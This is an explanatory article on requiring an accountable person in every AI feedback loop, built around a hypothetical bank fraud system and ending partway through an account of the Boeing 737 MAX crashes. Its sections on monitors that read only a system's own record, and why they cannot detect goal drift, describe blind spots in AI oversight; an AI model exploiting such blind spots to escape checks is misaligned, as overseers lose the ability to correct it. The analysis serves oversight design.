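# Requiring an accountable person in every feedback loop of an AI system

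## What the requirement says and where it comes from

Requiring an accountable person in every feedback loop is a proposed rule for governing artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Under the rule, every cycle by which a system senses, decides, learns or adapts must pass through a person who can change the outcome and who answers for it before the cycle completes. The rule has no single founding text. It is one of the strictest of the proposals usually called "human in the loop". Most of the others are milder and require, for example, a person only for important decisions, or a person who monitors the system and can stop it.

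In its 2019 guidelines, quoted in *Human Agency and Oversight*, the European Commission's expert group on AI came close to the strong version. The group defined human-in-the-loop as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of a system, and added that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable". The definition is still narrower than the rule, because it includes the ability to intervene but no duty to act, and it covers only decision cycles, which are only some of the cycles in an AI system.

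### Open loops, closed loops and slower loops

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs, and so its later behaviour. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, switches the heater on if the room is colder than the chosen setting, and measures again. The heat changes the next reading, which determines whether the heater stays on. A heater on a timer has no such loop, because it comes on at six every morning and goes off at eight however warm the room is. Engineers call this an open loop, because the heat has no effect on the timer.

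People can also close loops. If the owner of the timer wakes up cold and changes the start time to five, the owner has carried information from the room to the heater that had no other way to get there. This makes the owner a human node, meaning a person the loop must pass through to complete a cycle.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses a thermostat to explain the three functions that any control loop repeats in order: sensing, decision-making and intervention. Sensing turns some part of the environment into data. It is always partial, so someone has to choose what to measure, and the goal should guide that choice. Decision-making maps the data to an action, which requires a model of how the environment will respond, both now and later. Intervention carries out the action, and the next round of sensing picks up its effects. The rounds can be irregular.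 For example, a company may gather data for years before making a single decision to enter a new country. A decision to do nothing also completes the cycle.

Chin and colleagues point out that a thermostat reading the temperature once a year will not keep a room comfortable, however strong the heater. A human node who slows a loop down can therefore reduce the control that the node is there to secure.

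In some loops, a system also senses, decides about and acts on its own parts. Two such loops matter for AI. In a learning loop, data or grades from past behaviour change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. In an adaptation loop, a running system changes its memory, settings, instructions or tools without retraining. Both usually run more slowly than the loop that makes individual decisions, and both change the rule that the faster loop applies. Suppose a thermostat records when a family comes home and adjusts its own setting to suit. The person who chose 20°C and never looked again controls the heater only until the slower loop changes that setting.

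### A card-fraud system

A hypothetical bank's fraud detection system has four feedback loops. The system scores 1,000,000 card payments a day for the likelihood of fraud and blocks the 5,000 that score above a threshold. Every hour it adjusts the threshold using recent results, and every week it retrains its model on new data.

| Loop | What goes round | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Which details of a payment the system records and how it labels them; its own blocks shape the record, since a blocked payment never shows whether the cardholder would have disputed it | With every payment |
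| Deciding | Score, then block or pass, then the cardholder's or the thief's next payment, which the system scores in turn | 1,000,000 times a day, or about 12 a second |
| Adaptation | The past hour's results, then a new blocking threshold | 24 times a day |
| Learning | The week's confirmed frauds and false alarms, then new model parameters | Once a week |

The deciding loop completes a cycle whenever the system allows or blocks a payment, so it closes a million times a day, not just the five thousand times that it blocks one. The learning loop closes once a week, and each cycle determines how the system scores the next seven million payments.

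### Where a person can stand

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a single trip round the loop into four stages that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. In the card-fraud system these are collecting the payment's details, computing the score, choosing to block or pass, and refusing the payment. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) matches the stages to human sensing, perception, decision and response, and notes that a designer can automate each to a different degree. According to *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024), the evidence suggests that automating the other stages brings more benefits and fewer problems than automating the decision. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* reports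 that help with acquisition and analysis can improve on unaided human performance even when the machine is right only about 70% of the time. These findings favour keeping people at the decision stage. But retraining the machine is not one of the four stages, so a bank could put a person at every stage and still leave its weekly retraining to run by itself.

The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's role in a system. When a person is in the loop, they must act for the cycle to complete, so the system stops and waits if they are away. When a person is on the loop, they watch and may intervene, but the system carries on without them. When people are out of the loop, no one can intervene. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, uses similar categories: weapons that select targets and deliver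 force only on a human command, weapons that do so under an operator who can override them, and weapons that need no human input at all.

The rule calls for people in the loop in this strict sense, but usage elsewhere is loose enough to cause confusion. Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with a person on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that they were in effect out-of-the-loop weapons. The US defence department's directive applies the term "autonomous weapon system" to both supervised and unsupervised weapons, according to *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC). Researchers who study operators are stricter. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, class monitoring and supervising an automated system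 as forms of out-of-the-loop performance. By their definition, a fraud analyst who watches a dashboard all day is out of the loop, although the same analyst would be on the loop in the terms of the weapons debate.

An accountable person is identifiable in advance, has to explain the outcome, and can face consequences for it. Someone can take part in a feedback loop without being accountable. For example, a user who marks an email as spam helps train the filter, but nobody will ask that user to explain why the filter lost an important message the next day. Conversely, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing number of jobs in which operators have very high levels of responsibility and very little to do.

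Paying damages is also separate from being accountable. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* calls accountability, responsibility and liability "closely related yet different". The bank may compensate a traveller whose card it wrongly blocked abroad, and its insurer may refund the bank, without anyone having to explain the block or having had the power to prevent it. The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* holds those who build and run AI systems accountable according to their role, the context and their ability to act. The strong requirement makes that ability mandatory, so the person who answers must also be able to change the outcome.

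### Three proposals behind the requirement

The phrase "human in the loop" owes much to the study of supervisory control, in which an operator oversees a machine instead of steering it. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition: operators program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer "itself closes an autonomous control loop". This is nearly the opposite of the strong requirement, because researchers in supervisory control assumed that the machine would close the loop and asked what was left for people to do.

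Rahwan gives the person two jobs. One is to spot misbehaviour and correct it. For example, a credit-scoring system may refuse an adult because someone mistyped the applicant's age, and a clerk may notice the error from the photograph. The other is to serve as an "accountable entity" who bears the consequences of a mistake and so has a reason to prevent it. He finds it hard to think of an alternative until there is some way to punish algorithms. These jobs match the two parts of the human node, the power to change an outcome and the duty to answer for it. But Rahwan does not require an accountable person in every loop. The person may sit in a tight loop, like the operator of a drone, or in a much slower one, like the programmers in the multi-year development cycle of a self-driving car. Under the strong requirement, those programmers would cover only the development loop, and the car's driving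 decisions would need an accountable person too.

Rahwan also doubts that a single expert is enough where a system affects a whole society. A pilot who oversees an autopilot serves a goal that nobody disputes, but a news filter with millions of readers involves trade-offs between values and between groups. He argues that society has to settle these trade-offs first, through what he calls an algorithmic social contract. Similarly, the bank's analyst can release a payment that the system wrongly blocked, but has no obvious mandate to decide how many honest customers the bank may inconvenience for each fraud it stops. Requiring an accountable person in every loop does not by itself determine whose values that person should apply.

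Elliot Mckernon's *Keep humans in the loop* (2023) addresses the subject less directly. Mckernon wrote this post on the forum LessWrong for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, based on ideas by Justin Shovelain. His "loops" are the large systems that people live in, such as government, production, education and technology development, and the people in them are customers, workers, managers, voters and regulators as well as operators. He worries about coordination failure, in which everyone follows their own incentives to a result nobody wants. For example, countries may undercut one another's business taxes until all of them collect less than they would like. He argues that such failures are milder where people have some influence over a system and give moral consideration to those they deal with, and that the failures will get worse as automation removes those people. The post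 supports this argument with examples but calls it a hypothesis, which is fair, since none of the examples isolates the effect of having people present.

Mckernon pictures a society as a network and would rather automate its "leaves", the people with a single connection, than its "cut vertices", the people whose removal would split the network into separate parts. He does not ask for a person everywhere, since machines can take over work such as data entry with little harm. But automating the loops that produce AI multiplies automation elsewhere, so he urges developers to resist changes that remove people from those loops or leave them without power. The post thus draws attention to where a person stands in the network and gives a reason to care about the loops of AI development in particular. It does not require a named individual to answer for an outcome, and it relies on caution where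 the strong requirement would impose a rule. Caution may not be enough, because Schulman (2023), in the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, expects strong economic incentives to hand AI more and more decisions once it outperforms people at most jobs.

The condition for a human node differs slightly from Mckernon's. Every route by which a system's outputs return to its inputs can be drawn as a chain of arrows. The requirement holds only if removing the people would break every closed chain. Graph theorists call such a set of points a feedback vertex set. An analyst who approves each new blocking threshold satisfies this for the bank's adaptation loop. If an engineer later adds a script that can also write to the threshold, the loop can bypass the analyst, even though the analyst still approves changes as before.

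*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* (2024), another LessWrong post, is entirely about learning and adaptation. It distinguishes open-loop systems, such as a timer, from closed-loop systems, such as a thermostat. An open-loop system can be very good at its task but cannot adjust its behaviour to its results, so a person has to improve it and can apply judgement when doing so. A closed-loop system can observe how well its actions worked and change accordingly. The post therefore proposes restricting AI that can modify its behaviour without a training process that has a human in the loop, especially AI that improves itself or trains other AI, probably through a moratorium. Its estimate that this would give "perhaps" 20% more safety is a guess with no calculation behind it.

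Of the three proposals, this is the closest to the strong requirement, because it would not let the system change at all without the person present. It also shows where such a rule is easiest to overlook. The author concedes several difficulties, including that a language model with fixed parameters may look like an open loop and still change its behaviour through its memory or the text in its context, which is an adaptation loop without training. One commenter replied that a loop is closed only if some evaluation of the outputs is fed back along with the outputs themselves. Many chatbots would fall outside the restriction on that narrower definition, but inside it on the broader one, which counts any output that affects later inputs and behaviour. The post barely defines the role of the person in the training process, and does not say what this person must be able to refuse or that they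 answer for the result.

None of the three proposals singles out the sensing loop. The case for putting a person there comes from Chin and colleagues' account of control, in which sensing is always partial and the choice of what to measure comes before any decision. If an analyst in the card-fraud system approves every block but sees only the details the system has recorded, the system still determines the evidence the analyst uses to judge each payment.

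## How to tell whether a person is really part of a loop

An analyst at a bank may approve every block and still have no influence if the system does the same thing whatever the analyst answers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check for this, borrowed from computability theory, the mathematical study of which problems a machine can solve by following fixed steps.

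### The person as an oracle

Their model is the oracle machine, a program that can get outside help. At certain points, the program writes a question *w* in a designated space and receives an answer from a source called the oracle. If the oracle is a function *f*, the machine replaces *w* with *f*(*w*) and continues, without access to how the oracle reached the answer. When the machine stops, the contents of that space are its output.

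In this account, the developer writes the program, and the person is an oracle that the program queries for answers the developer could not supply. If the developer knew what the person would say, a line of code could replace the person. The person does not have to be right, or even consistent. For example, radiologists judge prostate scans more pessimistically later in the day, and the model can allow for this by treating the time of day as part of the question. Several people can also take turns as the oracle.

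Everything the machine might do with a given input forms a tree, which branches wherever a person's answer changes what the machine does next. A question is a real query if the tree branches there and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. Suppose the fraud system asks an analyst whether a cardholder is abroad. If the system never uses the answer, the tree does not branch. If the system runs one check for travellers and another for everyone else, the tree does branch. The question is then a real query if one check would block the payment and the other would let it through, but not if both would block it.

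The definition gives an awkward result when several people contribute. Suppose a junior analyst labels a payment as fraud or genuine, and a senior analyst can overturn either label. Both outcomes are still possible whichever label the junior analyst chooses, so by the definition only the senior analyst answers a real query. Yet if the senior analyst rarely disagrees, the junior analyst settles nearly every case. Chiodo and colleagues give a similar example about guessing the sum of two numbers, and conclude that whether a query is real depends on the whole computation. A fairer check is to hold everyone else's answers fixed and see whether changing one person's answer would change the output.

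### Three ways to involve a person

Chiodo and colleagues use real queries to define three set-ups. In trivial monitoring, the machine may send the person questions, but none is a real query, so the person can only stop the machine or let it continue. In an endpoint action, the machine sends exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. In an involved interaction, the machine sends more than one real query, possibly with no limit set in advance, and processes each answer before sending the next query.

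Their example is a route planner for a driver. With trivial monitoring, the driver enters a start and a destination, the planner shows one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it. With an endpoint action, the planner shows several routes, perhaps labelled as the fastest, the most fuel-efficient and the most reliable, and the driver picks one. With an involved interaction, the driver might begin by typing "I want to visit my sibling". The planner then alternates between working and asking questions, first about when the driver is travelling, then about when they have to arrive, and later about luggage and passengers. Each answer can affect the next question. The planner may eventually suggest a route, but it may also suggest taking the train, travelling on a day closer to the sibling's birthday, or staying at home because of the weather.

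These set-ups correspond to standard notions in computability theory. Under trivial monitoring, the machine computes a total function, which gives an output for every input without anyone's help. The other two are reductions, ways of solving one problem by using answers to another. An endpoint action is a many-one reduction, where the machine consults the oracle (here the person) once and returns the answer. An involved interaction is a Turing reduction, where the machine can consult the oracle repeatedly and process the answers. Turing reductions can solve more problems with the same oracle, which is one reason Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interactions. They also expect these interactions to give the person more chances to spot mistakes and apply their own values.

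The number of questions is a poor measure of involvement, though. With twenty yes-or-no questions from a fixed list, the planner could in principle offer the driver the same choice as a single menu of 2^20 (1,048,576) routes. The two designs are almost the same mathematically but very different for the driver, because nobody can read a menu of a million routes.

### What a stop button can and cannot do

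When Chiodo and colleagues test whether a query is real, they do not count stopping the machine as one of its outputs. In trivial monitoring, the planner computes one route for a given start and destination. The driver can only accept that route or get none, so the driver's answer affects whether the machine finishes but not which route it produces. If stopping did count, every machine with an off switch would contain a real query and the test would be useless.

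They still call stopping a crucial safety role, because a person who stops a machine in time prevents the harm its output would have done. Stopping also takes less skill than correcting. For example, a passenger who can't drive can still see that the car is heading for a wall.

In a feedback loop, stopping one output often produces a different one. A driver who rejects the only route gets no route, but the bank has no such neutral result, because a payment either goes through or does not. An analyst who cancels a block lets the payment through. Reviewing a block is therefore a real query, even if the analyst can only answer yes or no.

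Chiodo and colleagues cover systems in use and leave out human input during training and development, so applying their test to retraining goes beyond what they claim. But the test can be extended by treating the week's data as the input and the model that will run next week as the output. A manager who refuses the new model keeps last week's model in place, so the manager's answer does change the output. However, the manager can only choose between the two models, and can't correct a fault they share, such as blocking too many travellers.

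### Gates and switches

A real query shows that a person's answer matters, but not that the system waits for it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. On a well-known scale of automation, a computer that acts if a person approves is just one level below one that acts unless a person objects within a set time, but they argue that this step changes the person's role in kind, from a gate to a switch.

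The two tests can give different results. Baum and Laux treat a mandatory signature as a gate, however routine it is, so the person who signs is in the loop. Chiodo and colleagues would class the same arrangement as trivial monitoring if the person could only sign or stop the process. A supervisor who may rewrite any decision, but does not have to look at it, has real influence even though the loop does not wait for them. The strong requirement is that the loop must wait for the person and that the person's answer must be able to change the outcome.

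Whether a person is in the loop also depends on the process. In an example from Baum and Laux, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to intervene. The driver is in the loop for the lane change and on the loop for the route. The driver can influence emergency braking only by adjusting the settings beforehand.

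### What the person needs

A person can answer real queries at a gate and still contribute nothing of value. Even "what is 1 + 1?" is a real query if a wrong answer would change the output. A question whose answer the machine reverses is also a real query, because different answers still lead to different outputs. The definition of a real query describes the machine's possible paths, so it cannot show whether the person is thinking.

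Chiodo and colleagues discuss a case of this kind involving SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores to banks. The banks formally made the lending decisions, which looked like an endpoint action, but they relied on the scores so heavily that a fixed cut-off could have replaced them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice treated the scoring itself as an automated decision. Chiodo and colleagues call this a slip back into trivial monitoring. They suggest that an involved interaction would have prevented it, because a bank cannot automatically approve its way through a question that has no yes-or-no answer. It might have helped, but people can also answer open questions out of habit, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that frequent interaction can hide superficial engagement.

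Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, turn from the machine to the person. They argue that someone who oversees an AI system is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Understanding, which they call epistemic access: the person knows enough about the system, the risk and the available interventions to choose well. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
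- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Power to intervene, or causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives them only a "pseudo-option". A button that works but halts a whole production line is a real option, even if using it is unattractive.
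- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions may meet the other three conditions and use them to do harm.

Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues also argue that understanding, self-control and causal power together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. This supports the strong requirement's link between the power to change an outcome and the duty to answer for it. People's sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those with one.

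Making someone accountable does not automatically make them better at the job. Sterz and colleagues expect that having to explain themselves will often make people more attentive, but warn that it can also discourage them from intervening. If an analyst has to file a report after overruling the system but not after agreeing with it, agreeing is easier. The bank could reduce this problem by asking for reasons for a sample of both kinds of decision. Job design also matters. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects self-control with stimulating work and autonomy, and a job that consists of pressing "approve" is unlikely to offer either.

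### Tracking and tracing

The four conditions concern the person, but a system may still misuse a good answer that the person gives. Work on meaningful human control addresses this problem. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it stands for the principle that people should stay in control of decisions to use force and be morally responsible for them. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that being in the loop is not enough to satisfy this principle. A person may control one part of a process but not a more important part, or may only press a button when a light comes on.

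They propose two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. A fraud system tracks the bank's reasons if, for example, it blocks fewer foreign payments once the bank decides that stranding a traveller is worse than it had thought. A machine that reverses the analyst's answers fails this condition, even though its questions are real queries.

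The tracing condition requires that a system's behavior be traceable to at least one of its designers or users who properly understands it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say this understanding must be both moral and technical, and that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, says that arbitrarily making the safety driver of a self-driving car responsible would not satisfy the condition. The driver would need suitable training and a practical way to act on the responsibility.

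Neither condition requires a human node. Tracking depends mainly on how well the system's behaviour matches people's reasons. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with engineering theories of control, which focus on the causal link between controller and machine. A car could respond well to its passengers' reasons without any input from them during the trip, and a designer could satisfy tracing from an office. The strong requirement is stricter about the person's position in the loop, but having a person in the right position does not ensure that the system serves the right reasons. Kozlovski also points out that these reasons, when weighed against each other, sometimes favour no single course of action, which makes it harder to say what a system ought to track.

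### Where these arrangements fail

Chiodo and colleagues sort the failures of human-in-the-loop systems into five classes, ranging from purely technical to social. Three of their cases provide an example of each class.

| Class of failure | Instance |
|---|---|
| Machine components | In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying a pedestrian, variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" |
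| Process and workflow | The same car first warned its operator 0.2 seconds before the fatal collision |
| Human–machine interface | In 2019 the fire detection system at Notre-Dame Cathedral sent the message "fire" without an exact location |
| The person | In 2025 guards at the Melbourne Cricket Ground did not use a metal-detecting wand on two men whom an AI scanner had flagged, and both were carrying guns |
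| Outside circumstances | French fire alarms do not call the fire brigade automatically, so staff at Notre-Dame had to confirm the fire first |

A failure can belong to more than one class. At Notre-Dame, a guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and nobody called the fire brigade until more than 30 minutes after the first detection. The vague message, the guard's lack of training and the rule about alarms all contributed. In Melbourne, early reports blamed human error, but Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the guards may have been tired or may have lost faith in a scanner that raised so many false alarms. If so, the fault lay partly with the machine and the workflow.

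Different set-ups tend to fail in different ways. Trivial monitoring gives people little to do, so the main dangers are boredom, automation bias and a lack of courage to press stop. An endpoint action depends on a single decision, so a confusing screen can ruin it. In an involved interaction, roles can become unclear and fatigue can build up. These expectations are based on reasoning, without measured failure rates. The classes of failure came largely from one author's ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022, where developers repeatedly dismissed problems outside the technology as human error. The list is therefore useful for deciding where to look, but it does not show which failures are most common.

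### Does explaining an output make it harder to say who is responsible?

Chiodo and colleagues also claim that human-in-the-loop systems face an unavoidable trade-off between explainability and clear responsibility. In an involved interaction, each real query forces the machine to put part of its work in terms a person can understand, which replaces one large black box with several smaller ones. But every exchange makes it harder to establish which answer, or which step by the machine, caused a bad result. In an endpoint action, the person's contribution is plain, but most of the computation is hidden.

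The argument holds for some complicated interactions. Suppose a driver answers fifteen questions and the planner sends the car down a flooded road. If an earlier answer had been different, the planner would have asked different later questions, and even with a log, nobody knows how the driver would have answered them.

The problem largely disappears, however, when the questions come from a fixed list. The machine in the formal account is deterministic, so the same answers always produce the same output. An investigator with a full log can rerun it with one answer changed. For twenty yes-or-no questions, twenty reruns show whether changing any single answer would have changed the output, and further reruns can test combinations. A real AI system may be harder to rerun because it may behave randomly or have changed since the incident, but this difficulty doesn't come from asking more questions,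 and better records can reduce it.

The other half of the claim is mistaken because identifying who acted does not establish who is responsible. If a bank clerk sees only an unexplained score and approves it, it is easy to tell who approved it. But without an explanation, the clerk lacks the understanding that Sterz and colleagues' definition requires for moral responsibility. Hiding the computation to make attribution clearer would therefore tend to put the blame on an operator who had little real control, which Chiodo and colleagues want to avoid.

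The trade-off is therefore narrower than Chiodo and colleagues claim. Long exchanges in which the questions change can make it harder to work out how much each party contributed to an outcome. An accountable person named in advance still has to explain that outcome, although this does not settle how much of the blame belongs to the developer. Courts do not always need a precise division of causes. Chiodo and colleagues cite British asbestos cases in which employers were liable for adding to a worker's risk, although nobody could establish whose fibres had caused the disease.

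### When one person has two roles

Baum and Laux raise a difficulty for the strong requirement, because an accountable person in every loop would not amount to oversight by their definition. They define a human overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor a system and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. On their account, this role is always on the loop, because an overseer looks at a process from outside and is not needed for each decision. They would count a person who has to act before anything happens as part of the operation.

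The same person can hold both roles. A driver may set the destination, which the car needs before it can drive anywhere, and also watch the automated driving and take over if it fails. Baum and Laux accept that working inside a process brings engagement and familiarity, but warn that it can also take away the critical distance that oversight needs. At the bank, an analyst who decides on blocked payments all day may come to classify fraud much as the system does. If asked whether the system blocks too many payments from one country, the analyst would partly be reviewing their own decisions.

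Baum and Laux offer two remedies, and say that neither removes the tension. One is to add layers of oversight, with a second person reviewing overall patterns and a third checking compliance with the rules. The other is to design the system to expose disagreements, for example by comparing the operator's judgements with an independent benchmark. The strong requirement could provide some of the layering by itself if the bank put different people in different loops. A manager who approves new blocking thresholds, for example, has reason to look at overall error rates and did not make the individual decisions. But Baum and Laux's argument is conceptual, and they do not test whether separate overseers catch more mistakes.

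### A checklist for a human node

The tests combine into six questions, applied here to an analyst who reviews the 5,000 payments the bank's system blocks each day and can release any of them.

1. Does the loop wait for the person? No. The block takes effect at once and stays in place if the analyst does nothing, so the analyst is on the loop. The other 995,000 payments go through without reaching the analyst at all. To put the analyst in the loop for the 5,000, the bank would have to hold each payment until the analyst decided.
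2. Would a different answer change the outcome in the way the person intended? Yes, if releasing a payment lets it through. If the cardholder has to try again and the system blocks the second attempt as well, the release button is a pseudo-option.
3. Does the person know enough to answer? Not from the score alone. The analyst needs some way to tell an unusual but honest purchase from a theft, and has to know what a release will do.
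4. Does the person have the time and attention to use their own judgement? One sign of trouble is that a simple cut-off on the score would predict nearly all of the analyst's decisions. This is not proof, since the score may usually be right, but it is a reason to look more closely at the cases where it was wrong.
5. Does the person have fitting intentions? If the bank penalises analysts for releasing a fraudulent payment but never for leaving an honest customer stranded, it gives them a reason to leave every block in place.
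6. Is the person accountable for what they can control, and only for that? The bank can name the analyst in advance and ask them to explain each release or refusal. It cannot fairly ask them to answer for the threshold or the model, which they have no power to change, so those loops need accountable people of their own.

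## The sensing loop: what the person can see for themselves

The analyst who reviews blocked payments sees only what the bank's system has kept of each purchase. The system records some details, such as the amount, the shop and the country, and leaves out others, such as who was holding the card. It then selects 5,000 of the day's million payments to send to the analyst. Finally, it reduces each of these to a score, perhaps with a line of explanation. Each step loses information that the analyst can't recover from what remains. For example, two payments may have the same score for entirely different reasons.

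The process becomes a loop when its results affect what the system observes next. If the system blocks nearly every payment to one online shop, it soon receives almost no disputes from that shop's customers, because hardly any payments go through. Someone reading the weekly figures could mistake the low number of disputes for success.

Chin and colleagues list several ways sensing fails: distortion and bias, measurements that are too coarse, indicators that lag behind events, and sensors that stop working. A dead sensor is usually the easiest to notice because it leaves a gap in the data, but a biased sensor keeps supplying plausible numbers, and someone who has only those numbers may have no reason to doubt them.

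### When the record cannot settle the question

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, prove a limit on what anyone can learn from a system's own records. A person or institution with the authority to do so sets the system's goal, and drift occurs when the goal the system is pursuing departs from that one. The system's internal record is everything it can read, including its inputs, intermediate states, outputs and logs. A monitor reads this record and reports "drift" or "no drift". To certify the system, the monitor must be right on every run that could occur under the stated conditions.

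Their Proposition 1 concerns two possible runs that leave exactly the same record, although the system kept its goal in one and drifted in the other. No monitor that reads only the record can be right about both. The proof takes a few lines:

1. The monitor's answer depends only on the record, so it can be written as *M*(*σ*), where *σ* is the record.
2. Both runs have the same *σ*, so the monitor gives the same answer for both.
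3. The correct answers are different, so the monitor is wrong about one of the runs.

Adding monitors doesn't help if they all read the same record. A more intelligent monitor doesn't help either, since the proof assumes nothing about how the monitor works. A person who has only the record can't tell the two runs apart either, though they may sometimes guess correctly.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with an entry in a paper's bibliography. The entry has authors, a title, a journal and a year, and it would look the same whether or not the cited paper existed. A reader can find out whether it exists by searching the literature, but not by reading the citing paper more carefully. The search supplies reference information, which is evidence from outside the system's own record that someone can use to check its behaviour. Li and colleagues cite an audit that found references to nonexistent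 works in roughly one of every 277 biomedical papers in early 2026.

The formal example is a coding agent asked to update a particular service. The agent reaches the service through an alias, a name that stands for the real address. If the alias points to the wrong service, and that service responds exactly as the right one would, the agent's log is the same as if it had reached the right one. Authenticated proof of the service's identity would distinguish the two cases.

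The proposition applies only where such a pair of runs is possible, which Li and colleagues say has to be established for each system. When a program checks a mathematical proof, for example, the record may contain everything the verdict depends on. The program can then check the proof without outside help, although someone still has to approve the specification beforehand. The proposition also doesn't rule out useful statistical methods. A detector that flags unusual behaviour may catch many real faults even though it can't certify that there are none.

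The missing information also does not have to come from a person. Software can search a library catalogue or verify a service's identity. The proposition therefore supports only part of the case for a human node, because it shows that information must come from outside the record but not that a person must supply it. Li and colleagues argue for including people mainly on grounds of authority. In their view, people or institutions must decide what the goal is and when it may change, even if machines do the routine checking.

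### What a human node needs

A person checking a system's observations needs an independent channel. According to Li and colleagues, extra information is enough exactly when no two possible runs share both the record and the extra information but differ in the verdict. So if two runs with different verdicts leave the same record, the channel must give different results for them. A second screen connected to the same sensor would fail this condition, even if its display looked different.

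The person also needs raw samples, because sometimes the record contains the answer but the person sees only a summary of it. The same proof applies to summaries. If two different records produce the same summary, nobody who reads only the summary can tell which record it came from. Looking at the original data solves this problem, provided that the person picks the examples or draws them at random. If the system picks them, it is producing another summary. Raw samples can't replace an independent channel, though, because they contain only what the sensors recorded.

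Finally, the person needs authority over what the system measures. An analyst who discovers that the system discards a useful detail, but can't have it restored, has to make decisions using evidence they know is poor. The person's decision about what to measure should change what data the system collects.

### Blocked payments with no known outcome

The bank's system has no reference information to show whether its blocks were correct. Cardholders often notice and dispute fraudulent payments that the system lets through, but a blocked payment leaves no charge to dispute, so an honest purchase and an attempted theft can leave the same record. Suppose the system blocked 5,000 payments on both Monday and Tuesday, and thieves made 4,500 of them on Monday but only 2,500 on Tuesday. If the amounts, shops and scores are alike, the system's data won't show that it stopped five times as many honest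 customers on Tuesday.

Complaints reveal some of the honest payments that were blocked, but an honest customer may pay with another card and never call. The analyst learns a little more from released payments, since these go through and the cardholder can then dispute them. But the analyst releases the payments that look honest, so their outcomes are weak evidence about the ones that stay blocked.

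Li and colleagues include classification and risk pre-screening among the tasks that call for periodic audits, in which a sample is checked against reference labels, which are trusted judgements of the right answer. To get these labels, the bank's staff could draw 200 of the 5,000 blocked payments at random each day, call the cardholders on the numbers already on file, and ask whether they had tried to make the payment. If 60 said yes, the bank would estimate that 30% of that day's blocks, or 1,500, were mistakes. The 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the range is roughly 1,200 to 1,800.

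The calls would also produce errors, because some people don't answer, forget a purchase or lie. Alternatively, the bank could let through a small random share of the payments it would normally block, and wait for disputes. This would show what happens when such payments go ahead, but the bank would have to cover the thefts, and the results would arrive late. Both methods need someone with the authority to order them and pay for them. The main use of the results is to show the bank how often it is wrong, though they could also be used in retraining.

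The bank would have to repeat the audit, because the relation between inputs and correct labels can change while the inputs look the same, as Li and colleagues note. For example, thieves might start to imitate tourists' spending just as the number of real tourists falls. The payments would look much as before, but more of them would be thefts. Even a good audit gives only a rate, so someone has to contact a particular traveller to find out whether that traveller is honest.

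### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two air accidents show what can happen when people have to act on a faulty reading they cannot check. The Boeing 737 MAX had a new automatic function called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. In manual flight with the wing flaps up, it pushed the nose down by adjusting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was too high. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first accident, explains that the aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

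On 28 October 2018, maintenance staff in Denpasar replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air aircraft. The new one had an error of 21 degrees, which the installation test did not detect. The next morning the aircraft crashed into the sea soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board.

As the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, the warning that an aircraft is close to a stall. The displays then showed messages that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. At one point the captain's altimeter showed 340 feet and the first officer's showed 570. Nothing in the cockpit showed the angle of attack. Boeing had intended every aircraft to display an alert when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the software activated it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which about 20% of airlines had chosen and Lion Air had not.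 Neither the flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned MCAS.

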